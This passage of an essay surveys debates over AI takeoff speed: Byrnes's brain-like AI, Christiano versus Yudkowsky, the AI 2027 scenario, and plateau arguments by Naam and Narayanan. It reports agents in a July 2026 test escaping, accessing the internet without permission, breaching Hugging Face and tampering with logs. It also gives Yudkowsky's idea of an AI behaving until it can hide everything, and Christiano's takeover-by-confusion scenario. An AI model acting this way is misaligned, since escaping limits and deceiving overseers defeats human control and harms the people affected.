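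Developers are also trying to work around the frozen parameters. In February 2026 Sakana AI described a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small change to an LLM's parameters. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning, and believes that nobody will achieve it by modifying how developers train LLMs. He does not argue for that belief in the post, but it matters, because an LLM that kept learning on the job would remove the weakness he describes without the need to start again with a different method.

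### Why so little work might remain

Byrnes estimates that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, it will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to turn it into a superintelligence. He says the 2025 forecasting scenario AI 2027 puts the same step at millions of person-years.

The gap between these figures comes largely from imitation. LLMs became useful quickly because they learn from what people have written, but Byrnes expects progress to get harder where human knowledge runs out. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, did with Go and chess. Most of the work would go into reaching human-level understanding at all, and he thinks anything that could stop the system from going further would have stopped it earlier. Since nobody will pay much attention to the system until it does something LLMs can't, the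 better LLMs get, the later in its development people will notice it.

Byrnes also expects developers to do little work to prepare the new kind of AI for individual jobs. To get an LLM to run a restaurant, they might collect emails from successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. He expects the new AI to learn on the job, as a person does.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in long comments beneath the post. He said the difference in the restaurant example was real but would hardly affect takeoff if AI systems could collect the data and build the simulator themselves, quickly and cheaply. For the AlphaZero comparison, he estimated that ten times as much compute raised the program's strength by perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations of ability among human players. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median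 and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5, so going from one to the other would take roughly 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI systems that match the best humans, Greenblatt expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times the compute.

How much this would slow things down depends on the size of the first system. If ten chips can train an AI to a skilled human level, 300 times as many is 3,000 chips, which a large company could set aside immediately. But 40,000 times as many is 400,000 chips, which would occupy a very large data centre. Greenblatt's numbers therefore weaken Byrnes's argument much more if the new method needs many chips at first.

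Byrnes challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to say what would slow it. The obstacle would have to let a system do impressive things yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency. An early version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take research. He adds that the core of a modern LLM could be explained in thirty pages, but LLMs still took years to develop. Byrnes expects a shortcut. Once researchers understand the outline of how the brain works, they could fill in the rest quickly, because neuroscientists have already published something like 100,000 papers on the details. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely.

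### The hardware that is already there

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run, or even train, a human-level AI that thinks at human speed. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In practice he imagines a few researchers training it on ten or so data-centre chips for a couple of weeks, the "brain in a box in a basement" of his subtitle. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this, and governments that watch only the giant data centres would miss most of them.

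A hardware overhang exists when there are already far more chips than a new method needs, so a discovery can spread at once to machines built for something else. *Interesting tweet*, a short LessWrong post, gives the simplest case, in which someone finds a method 1,000 times as efficient as LLMs and can run it in the giant data centres already built for them. Byrnes expects the world's chips to be enough for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, so no one would have to wait for new factories.

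Greenblatt draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same chips. If the method works badly before it works well, the people with the most computing power will be the first to get much out of it. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a far bigger cluster will have a system that automates large parts of AI research. Byrnes's post has a partial answer. Researchers would find the easy savings early, while the method still looked irrelevant, because nobody runs a year-long training when a few months of work would make it much shorter. That only helps if the method stays obscure, which is getting harder to count on. Researchers who doubt that scaling is enough are betting billions of dollars on other approaches, so they will probably not be working in obscurity or on a small scale. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers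 are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes two famous doubters, Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who says that AI has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

Byrnes replied to a similar point about LeCun, who published a plan for a different kind of AI in 2022, by saying that the right method may have existed for ten years or more without doing anything people noticed. If LeCun's programme started to use language and solve problems that LLMs can't, Byrnes would expect superintelligence within zero to two years. Large budgets would change who gets there first, but he doubts they would give much warning.

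### Would someone have found it already?

One objection is that a method this cheap and valuable should attract many people, so someone should have found it already. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely come from sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He suggests that a proof may just be hard to find, and could still turn out to be simple.

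Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, tries to estimate the wait. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted *T* years has a chance of

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

of ending within the next *t* years. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was nine years old. That gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the 25% point comes after about five years. The calculation relies on one gap in each case and on his choice of which discoveries count, so it mainly shows that a long wait is not a safe assumption.

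Alexander nevertheless doesn't expect the new method to cause a foom. He argues that companies will keep scaling LLMs while that works, and if it stops working, they will try alternatives that researchers already have. Progress would then resume from where LLMs left off, at about the same rate.

Greenblatt also thinks a new method would fit into existing trends, because developers could combine an early, weak version with LLMs or train it partly on human text. Byrnes doubts that the mixture would help. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she says "huh?", and a module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words would probably get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from imitation, and that practice on random computer code can improve LLMs' performance elsewhere. Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately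 useful pieces, because evolution can only keep changes that help at the time. But engineers don't have to copy the pieces in the order in which they evolved, and a modern steam engine rebuilt part by part may do nothing until the last part is in.

In mid-2025 Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to the basement scenario, which he defined as a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He gave a 10% chance to a milder surprise, a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI fully automates AI research. He gave only about a 30% chance to superintelligence arriving basically through scaled-up LLMs. He and Byrnes therefore agree that something new will probably be necessary on the way, but they disagree about how abruptly it would arrive.

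Greenblatt also thought the enormous investment in AI was some evidence for a gradual takeoff, because people who expected a gradual takeoff had predicted it and people who expected a sudden one had not. He weighed this evidence at about two to one in favor of a gradual takeoff, so someone who had been 90% sure of a sudden one should drop to about 82%.

### What 2026 does to the premise

If LLMs become good enough researchers, they may find the new method themselves. Byrnes expects them to remain useful tools, like search engines and code libraries, and to stay worse than people at inventing a new kind of AI. He added in mid-2026 that who invents it makes little difference to safety work, though it may affect when it is invented. It matters more for takeoff, because LLMs that could invent a new kind of AI would already be doing much other research inside the companies with the most chips,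 and the new system would arrive in a world already quite different from today's.

An LLM helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which has made it an awkward example for Byrnes. It still supports his point that a prize does not guarantee a quick discovery. But in March he had cited mathematicians' impression that LLMs were not producing useful new concepts, and further successes of this kind count against that claim. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis says that if LLMs' capacity for original work in mathematics kept growing, they might also do original AI research and invent methods outside deep learning that generalise better than they do. In that case, LLMs could bring about superintelligence quickly without reaching it themselves.

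On 4 December 2026, two weeks after Alpöge announced the proof, Byrnes (2026) wrote in *My AGI safety research* that the threat he works on is the same as in 2019, and that the brain's learning algorithm is "different from and more powerful than LLMs". His view allows for LLMs that keep getting better at some things, so success at proving theorems does not refute it. But he cannot explain away every success this way, because he counts reinforcement learning as part of what "LLM" now means. His view would be very hard to reconcile with an LLM that built a new field of science from its own ideas, or a billion-dollar company on its own. A proof of an existing conjecture, with a human choosing the approach, is a less direct test.

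## The case for a fast but continuous takeoff from language models

Other researchers expect LLMs to reach superintelligence themselves, or to invent whatever does. They think this could take from months to a few years, and that people paying attention will see it begin. The argument owes most to Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. His 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* took up some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

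### Why weaker versions should come first

Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so someone usually builds the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would also have almost as large an effect. So before any AI is superb at research, there should be one that is good at it, and that AI will already be speeding up science and the economy. He thought history mostly supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

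He expected investors to behave accordingly. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have profited by spending half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world. By the time anyone could build the more dangerous system, many companies would already be spending heavily on similar systems, and an obscure project would have little chance of overtaking them all.

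Christiano considered the gap between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a sudden leap. He answered that natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, not animals that were more useful, and the ability to do science appeared as a side effect. AI developers work directly on making AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to improve more steadily.

He called his view "slow takeoff" and proposed testing it by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At roughly the recent rate of 3%, it takes more than two decades. In a sudden leap, annual growth would go from 3% to 3,000% without a period of growth around 30%.

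A "slow" takeoff has always meant a continuous rise, not a plateau. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson, whose model of takeoff prompted the comparison, estimated that going from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them would take about three years. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

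### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's post, and the two then argued about it in a chat room. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions would exist but doubted that they would matter much. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

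Yudkowsky also thought that laws and institutions would keep AI's progress from showing up in economic statistics. If an AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients hardly benefit, because trials and approval take far longer than the design. He therefore expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules killed everyone.

His most interesting objection is that an AI's behaviour can change all at once even if its ability to hide what it is doing improves smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would notice the rest, and to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

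Christiano asked in reply why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds. If it improves gradually, he argued, it should overtake them when it is about as fast as they are, so its early doublings will take about a year. He imagined AI eventually doubling the speed of AI research as a whole, even with every real bottleneck included. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He also argued that if some system could take off in a day, a system that could take off in a month would have existed years earlier and done so first.

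If the intervals kept halving, from six months to three and so on, the fifth interval would last about eleven days. Christiano did not say they would, but his kind of takeoff can clearly end at a speed close to Yudkowsky's, and the two disagree about the years before that.

Christiano thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. In general, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. They looked for something to bet on but found little, since Yudkowsky's theory is mostly about the end and is vague about what comes before. Yudkowsky did agree that 10% growth in a year, clearly caused by AI, would look like the start of Christiano's prediction coming true. No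 such growth had appeared by late 2026.

Yudkowsky's point about institutions is a good objection to the test, but a weaker one to the takeoff itself. Even some people who expect a continuous takeoff dislike measuring it by world output, because people could lose control of AI before economic growth sped up much. But an AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to let its models write code and run experiments, so AI research could speed up while the rest of the economy changed little. Since 2021, people who expect a continuous takeoff have increasingly based their arguments on what happens inside AI companies.

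### A workforce that improves itself

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from AI that can handle every stage of AI development, from choosing a research question to training the next model. They then ask what would happen if the developer never got another chip:

1. The developer runs many copies of the AI on the chips it already has. This gives it a research workforce far larger than its human one.
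2. The workforce finds better training methods, data and code.
3. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
4. The larger or better workforce looks for the next improvements.

Eth and Davidson conclude that the first AI able to do all of this could produce dramatically better AI within months. They also expect progress to speed up before then, as AI takes over one research task after another, so their argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap.

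The best-known statement of the case is now *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the two papers are not independent. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best.

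They also estimate how large the workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. So the estimate is

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, Chan and colleagues put it at between 2 million and 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that AI as good as top researchers will cost about as much to run as present models do. It also leaves no computing power for OpenAI's customers.

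A workforce thousands of times larger would not make progress thousands of times faster. Chan and colleagues name four kinds of friction. New ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and a shortage of either could slow progress. Some tasks may be so hard to automate that the rest of the research has to wait for them. Finally, some steps take a long time however clever the researchers are. Training runs, for example, can last three months or more.

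But the workforce would keep growing. Chan and colleagues calculate that even at today's pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Under their central estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if there were no other frictions. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs cheaper, so the frictions may shrink as the research advances.

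Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They say that AI had not yet raised researchers' productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. The case also depends on LLMs taking over the whole research process, including whatever they do worst. If Byrnes is right that LLMs cannot invent a new kind of AI, they might speed up ordinary engineering a great deal and still leave the hardest part of the research to people.

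### The AI 2027 timetable

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) turns this mechanism into a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. It measures OpenBrain's speed with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that in one week the company improves its algorithms as much as it would in a week and a half without AI. Both figures include time spent waiting for experiments.

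OpenBrain's model Agent-1 gives the company a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, and later versions raise this to 2. In January 2027, Agent-2 raises it to 3. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. But it is only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at judging which experiments are worth running, so human researchers still choose the direction and manage teams of AIs.

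Agent-3 follows in March and is the scenario's first superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as AI that can do the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at about 30 times human speed. The company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because the copies have to share a limited supply of computing power.

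Six months later, in September, Agent-4 is better than any human at the whole job of AI research. The next two milestones in the forecast are an AI vastly better than the best human researchers and then one vastly better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches both in about three months, by December, when it has Agent-5.

For each step, the forecasters estimate how long people would need without AI, then shorten that time according to how much AI is speeding up the work. At a multiplier of 24, for example, a step that would take people eight years takes four months. As the multiplier rises, later steps can be larger and still take less time. The same delay also leaves a rival further behind. At a steady multiplier of 24, a company six months behind is missing twelve years of ordinary progress, so a continuous takeoff can still leave one company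 far ahead.

*AI 2027* also includes a plateau, but places it far above human ability. Suppose human researchers had been halving the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year, and AI then made that progress 100 times faster. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran into diminishing returns and physical limits. In less than six weeks, it would fall to between a thirtieth and a thousandth of its old level, and then level off.

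An obvious objection is that the scenario's later multipliers have little basis in observation. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* calls its 2,500-fold speed-up colossal and reasonably asks for more detail on which activities make up AI research, which would help to show which of them could hold up the rest. The scenario itself acknowledges that its uncertainty grows sharply after 2026. It estimates that going from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone would take about a year, but could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Ten weeks would be hard to distinguish from foom, while five years would give governments time to pass laws and see how they worked.

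The authors considered 2027 the most likely date, though their medians were somewhat later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that they sharply shortened their forecasts in November 2026. That same month, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) cited Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI was already speeding up research as much as it does in March 2027 in the scenario.

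### Christiano's warning

Christiano thinks this kind of takeoff may be close. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he spoke as a private citizen, not for OpenAI, and gave about a one-in-three chance that developers will have superintelligence within a year unless they slow down. He described superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling or competing with. He put the risk of AI taking over within that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed.

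He gave more alarming numbers in the lectures. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, quotes him as saying that if development went as fast as possible, an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. He also put the chance of misaligned AI disrupting his listeners' lives within a year at "maybe 20 percent". The figures differ partly because he was estimating different things. The coin flip assumes that developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and the 20% includes people harmed by collateral damage as well as people an AI kills or enslaves.

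His main short-term worry is the automation of AI research, which increases both the amount and the quality of research labour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it is urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. He wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If they don't, he fears, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through the intelligence explosion, and American companies would no longer feel able to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

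Mowshowitz says that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. But the timing counts against him on his old test, because if superintelligence arrived by late 2027, output would probably not have time to double over four years beforehand. The test could still come out in his favour if the time needed to build factories and change laws limited growth for a while afterwards, so that output grew by 30% and then 50% a year before it doubled in one. But world output would then have given hardly any warning of superintelligence, as Yudkowsky said in 2021. The earlier acceleration would have been in AI research.

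### What people would see beforehand

In Yudkowsky's foom scenario, the winning project may look unimpressive until shortly before it takes off. A continuous takeoff should give more warning. AI would do a growing share of AI research, researchers could measure how much faster they were working, investment would become enormous, and several companies would remain close competitors for a long time. Some of this has already happened. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are now investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

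Christiano's view also predicts that people will see clumsy versions of dangerous behaviour before competent ones. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up a message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This failure fits Christiano's prediction. It doesn't fit well with the idea that an AI will behave until it can conceal everything, because these agents misbehaved and were caught. Still, nobody can tell from these agents whether a more careful system is waiting until it can avoid being caught.

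The warnings may also reach very few people. Companies use their newest models internally first, and Chan and colleagues think companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. A takeoff that looked continuous on a company's own charts could then seem sudden to everyone else.

Christiano's view of where takeoff ends sounds much like Yudkowsky's. He argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could outmatch people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he said in the lectures that such a system could recruit human allies and make it unclear whether an AI or a government was causing the trouble. Others who take the continuous view seriously are less sure about the end point. Chan and colleagues allow that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman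 in general, and that even general superintelligence might have to wait for experiments, materials and permits.

In 2021, Yudkowsky granted several of Christiano's intermediate steps but answered that everyone would still die. Christiano now thinks that no single existing approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes that AI systems will find a better one during the intelligence explosion. That requires a period when the systems are good enough at research to help and people can still check their work. A continuous takeoff would provide such a period, though by his current estimates it might last only a few months.

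## The case for a plateau or a slow climb near human level

Many people who accept that AI will soon do most of the work in AI laboratories still don't expect an intelligence explosion. Their reasons differ and lead to different predictions. Some think LLMs cannot go far beyond the people whose writing they learned from. Others expect AI to pass that point, but think that each further gain will take more resources than the last, or that the need for human decisions, chips and factories will keep slowing progress. Evidence that refutes one of these arguments may not refute the others.

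### Learning from human writing

Larger networks predict human writing better in pretraining, but even a perfect imitation of an average person is only as clever as an average person. The training text includes little by geniuses and nothing by anyone smarter than the smartest human. A model trained only this way might become extremely good at what people already do and then level off. It might produce in one pass an article that a team would spend weeks drafting and correcting. That would be very useful, but it would not give the model ideas beyond the team's reach.

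To get further, AI would have to write better training text itself. Suppose each generation is *k* times as capable as the last and needs *k* times as many parameters. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule of thumb for getting the most out of a training run, it also needs about *k* times as much text. A larger model has to write that text, using *k* times as much computation per word, so the whole text takes *k*² times as much. If computing power grows only *k*-fold per generation, each generation takes *k* times as long as the one before. If *k* = 2 and the first generation takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight years. Capability and the time per generation both double, so capability grows linearly over time.

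How fast capability grows depends heavily on the assumptions. If computing power grew fourfold per generation, each generation would take a year and capability would double annually. No one knows, however, what "twice as capable" means for a mind. IQ scores rank people against one another, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 100.

Training on human text also limits a model less than it seems to. A physics paper reports an experimental result that the researchers did not know in advance. To predict such results reliably, a model would have to understand the physics better than they did.

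The more important reply is that reinforcement learning does not depend on human examples. It favours any attempt that passes a check, whether or not a person could have produced it. AlphaGo Zero showed this for Go, and LLMs have since gone beyond existing human results in mathematics. Examples include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that the Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours.

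The simple version of the argument, in which human writing sets a ceiling for LLMs in every field, therefore no longer holds. A narrower version survives, in which the ceiling remains only in fields that lack the quick and reliable scoring that reinforcement learning needs. A computer can check a proof, but a drug trial takes years, and nobody agrees on how to score a political strategy. LLMs might become superhuman mathematicians long before they become superhuman biologists. The narrower version would be wrong if LLMs regularly outdid leading experts at work whose quality takes years to judge. Even if it is right, an intelligence explosion might still happen. In the passage that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research is easy to score, since researchers can check its results much as they check mathematics.

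Guesses about which fields LLMs would master next have quickly become outdated. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert thought it was unclear what LLMs would master that year beyond code and command-line computer work, though he expected some new skills. By autumn, mathematics was one of them. His main claim, that self-improvement is real but will not cause a fast takeoff, does not depend on where LLMs succeed next.

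### Gains that cost more each time

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which puts *k* in Yudkowsky's chain reaction at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. If people made AI 10% better and *k* were 0.2, the better AI would add another 2%, then 0.4% and so on, for a total of 12.5%. The loop helps, but progress still depends on people adding more money, chips and ideas.

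Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that each researcher's token use there grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each one ran grew only 1.6-fold. If the relationship is a power law, the exponent is about 0.1:

124^0.1 ≈ 1.6.

Ten times as many tokens would then yield about 25% more experiments. That is a very small gain, but the number of experiments may be the wrong measure. Experiments need chips, which researchers have to share, so their number might have risen slowly however good the AI was. Some of the extra tokens may also have gone into choosing better experiments.

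Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of AI progress speeding up, but in November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI had caused most of it, perhaps 80%. Naam acknowledges the finding but complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. Progress can also speed up despite diminishing returns. Smith describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in which AI progress has sped up even though each unit of progress has become more expensive, because spending has grown faster than that cost.

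An older argument of Naam's has held up less well. He used protein folding as an example of the kind of computational problem that would hold back a self-improving AI. AlphaFold 2 later predicted the structures of many proteins without solving the general problem, which shows that a problem can be intractable in the worst case but manageable in the cases people care about.

### The choice of scale

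Whether returns diminish can depend on how one measures them. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, suggested that designing machines might be like chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time *T* it would have grown roughly in proportion to

*T* log(*T*).

It would climb slowly, with no ceiling. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of time, it would grow only 2.2-fold, barely more than if the growth were linear.

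But chess ratings are logarithmic. In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. If ten times the computing power always adds 400 points, the returns diminish sharply in rating points, even though the odds of beating a given opponent rise in proportion to computing power. Scores on AI tests have a similar problem, because a test with a maximum score must produce a flattening curve once models do well on it, however fast they are improving.

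The main objection to Naam's curve fits is that they depend on the scale used to measure AI, though he has a possible answer. An explosion depends on a closed loop in which better AI leads to more research and more research leads to better AI. If a new scale makes every percentage gain in AI look twice as large, each 1% gain appears to produce half as much research, and the two changes cancel out. The choice of scale still matters if the two halves of the loop use different scales. Naam's evidence includes token counts, numbers of experiments and test scores, so he has to convert between them, and he calls his estimate tentative.

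Naam's argument is stronger when he compares tests with real work. METR rates AI by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. One extrapolation from test scores implied that on 1 September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had predicted.

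Critics have suggested that the index behind the extrapolation is a poor measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks were impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot at an 80% threshold. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an AI would drop below 80% by failing just 6% of the rest. Even so, a research manager has to deal with vague and impossible requests, so a test that includes them may be a better guide to automation than one that leaves them out.

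### What more agents add

In his October essay, Naam considers the argument that millions of AI copies could make up for the limits of each one. He thinks that more agents mainly add speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. To compare experiments with the models that predict an explosion, he draws curves for up to 100 agents and then extends them to a billion. The curves may not keep their shape over that ten-million-fold increase. The larger chart scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit, so it shows how the gains tail off but not how large they were to begin with.

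Smith's introduction to that essay mentions the Navier–Stokes solution, an awkward case because many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. Nobody knows whether a single agent could have found it given more time. If so, the swarm only added speed. Naam leaves open whether swarms can produce the repeated conceptual breakthroughs that self-improvement might need.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a small experiment in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrote another agent's harness. They graded the second agent on machine learning and programming tasks with a fixed budget, and kept a rewrite only if the new agent scored better on data it had not seen. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that company engineers had developed over two years scored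 0.749. The last improvement came at step 85, so the run had not obviously stalled, but two further runs kept only two and four rewrites.

The improvements carried over to other tasks, including weather forecasting, which was not used in the selection. But the agent proposing the rewrites stayed the same, so in the notation of Liu and colleagues, *X* improved while *I* did not. When Srikanth and colleagues let one of the improved agents propose the rewrites, it found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at this than the original. The experiment shows that AI can improve a research agent faster than a team of engineers did, but not whether the improvements speed up the next round, which Naam doubts.

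Growth could also fall between a steady climb and a true runaway. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date, as it does in Chalmers's example. Growth can reach infinity only if the time each cycle of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every new generation needs at least a month of training, that cannot happen, but a dozen large improvements could still fit into a year.

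Naam's argument implies that AI will improve at a steady or slowing pace, but it doesn't imply a limit on how good AI eventually becomes. Smith says the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an explosion. The clearest evidence against Naam would be a company whose software improved by a larger percentage every year while its chips and staff stayed the same.

### The work left between tasks

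In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research and development its models were handling, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who posts on Substack as aisnakeoil, replied that they were conflating six different things: delegating a task, automating a task, automating a process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

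Each of these steps can happen without the next. A researcher may delegate an experiment to an AI and still have to step in halfway through. Even if the AI does every experiment unaided, someone may still have to decide which ones to run and what the results mean. A company can automate the whole process and get more papers but few better models. Faster progress may come from a better tool that does nothing to improve the next tool. Even a real feedback loop can be too weak to cause runaway growth, as Naam's numbers illustrate.

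Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. In 2025 many people expected that once AI could write nearly all code, output would soar and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. They have also run into poor code quality, maintenance problems and burnout. Narayanan says AI research is not guaranteed to follow the same pattern, but that we should expect it to by default.

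The comparison is useful, but an AI developer has a better chance than a software company of turning extra work into progress, because it can measure within days whether a new method trains a model more cheaply. A software company has to find out what its customers want, and writing more code does not help much with that.

Narayanan also points to what he calls the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive, but science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult the same few models may end up with similar ideas. He thinks it is probably too early to tell whether this will hurt AI companies. His own group found weaknesses in research agents' creativity and judgment, but he does not base his argument on them because developers might soon fix them.

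The paradox is hard to test because Narayanan believes that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. But some parts of AI research are easier to judge. If the cost of training a model to a given standard fell faster and faster as AI took over the work, that would be strong evidence against his view in this field.

He instead expects AI to do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the work in between, which is hard to specify but still essential. The highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was at zero in September, and he predicts no sudden change even if AI comes to do every specifiable task in most office jobs.

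AI can speed up progress a lot even if people must still do some of the work. If a project takes 100 hours and people must do 10 of them, then AI that does the rest instantly makes the project ten times as fast. At that rate, ten years of progress would take one year, which would be an intelligence explosion by most definitions. The pace would stay close to today's only if the human work made up a large share of the total, or grew as the rest sped up.

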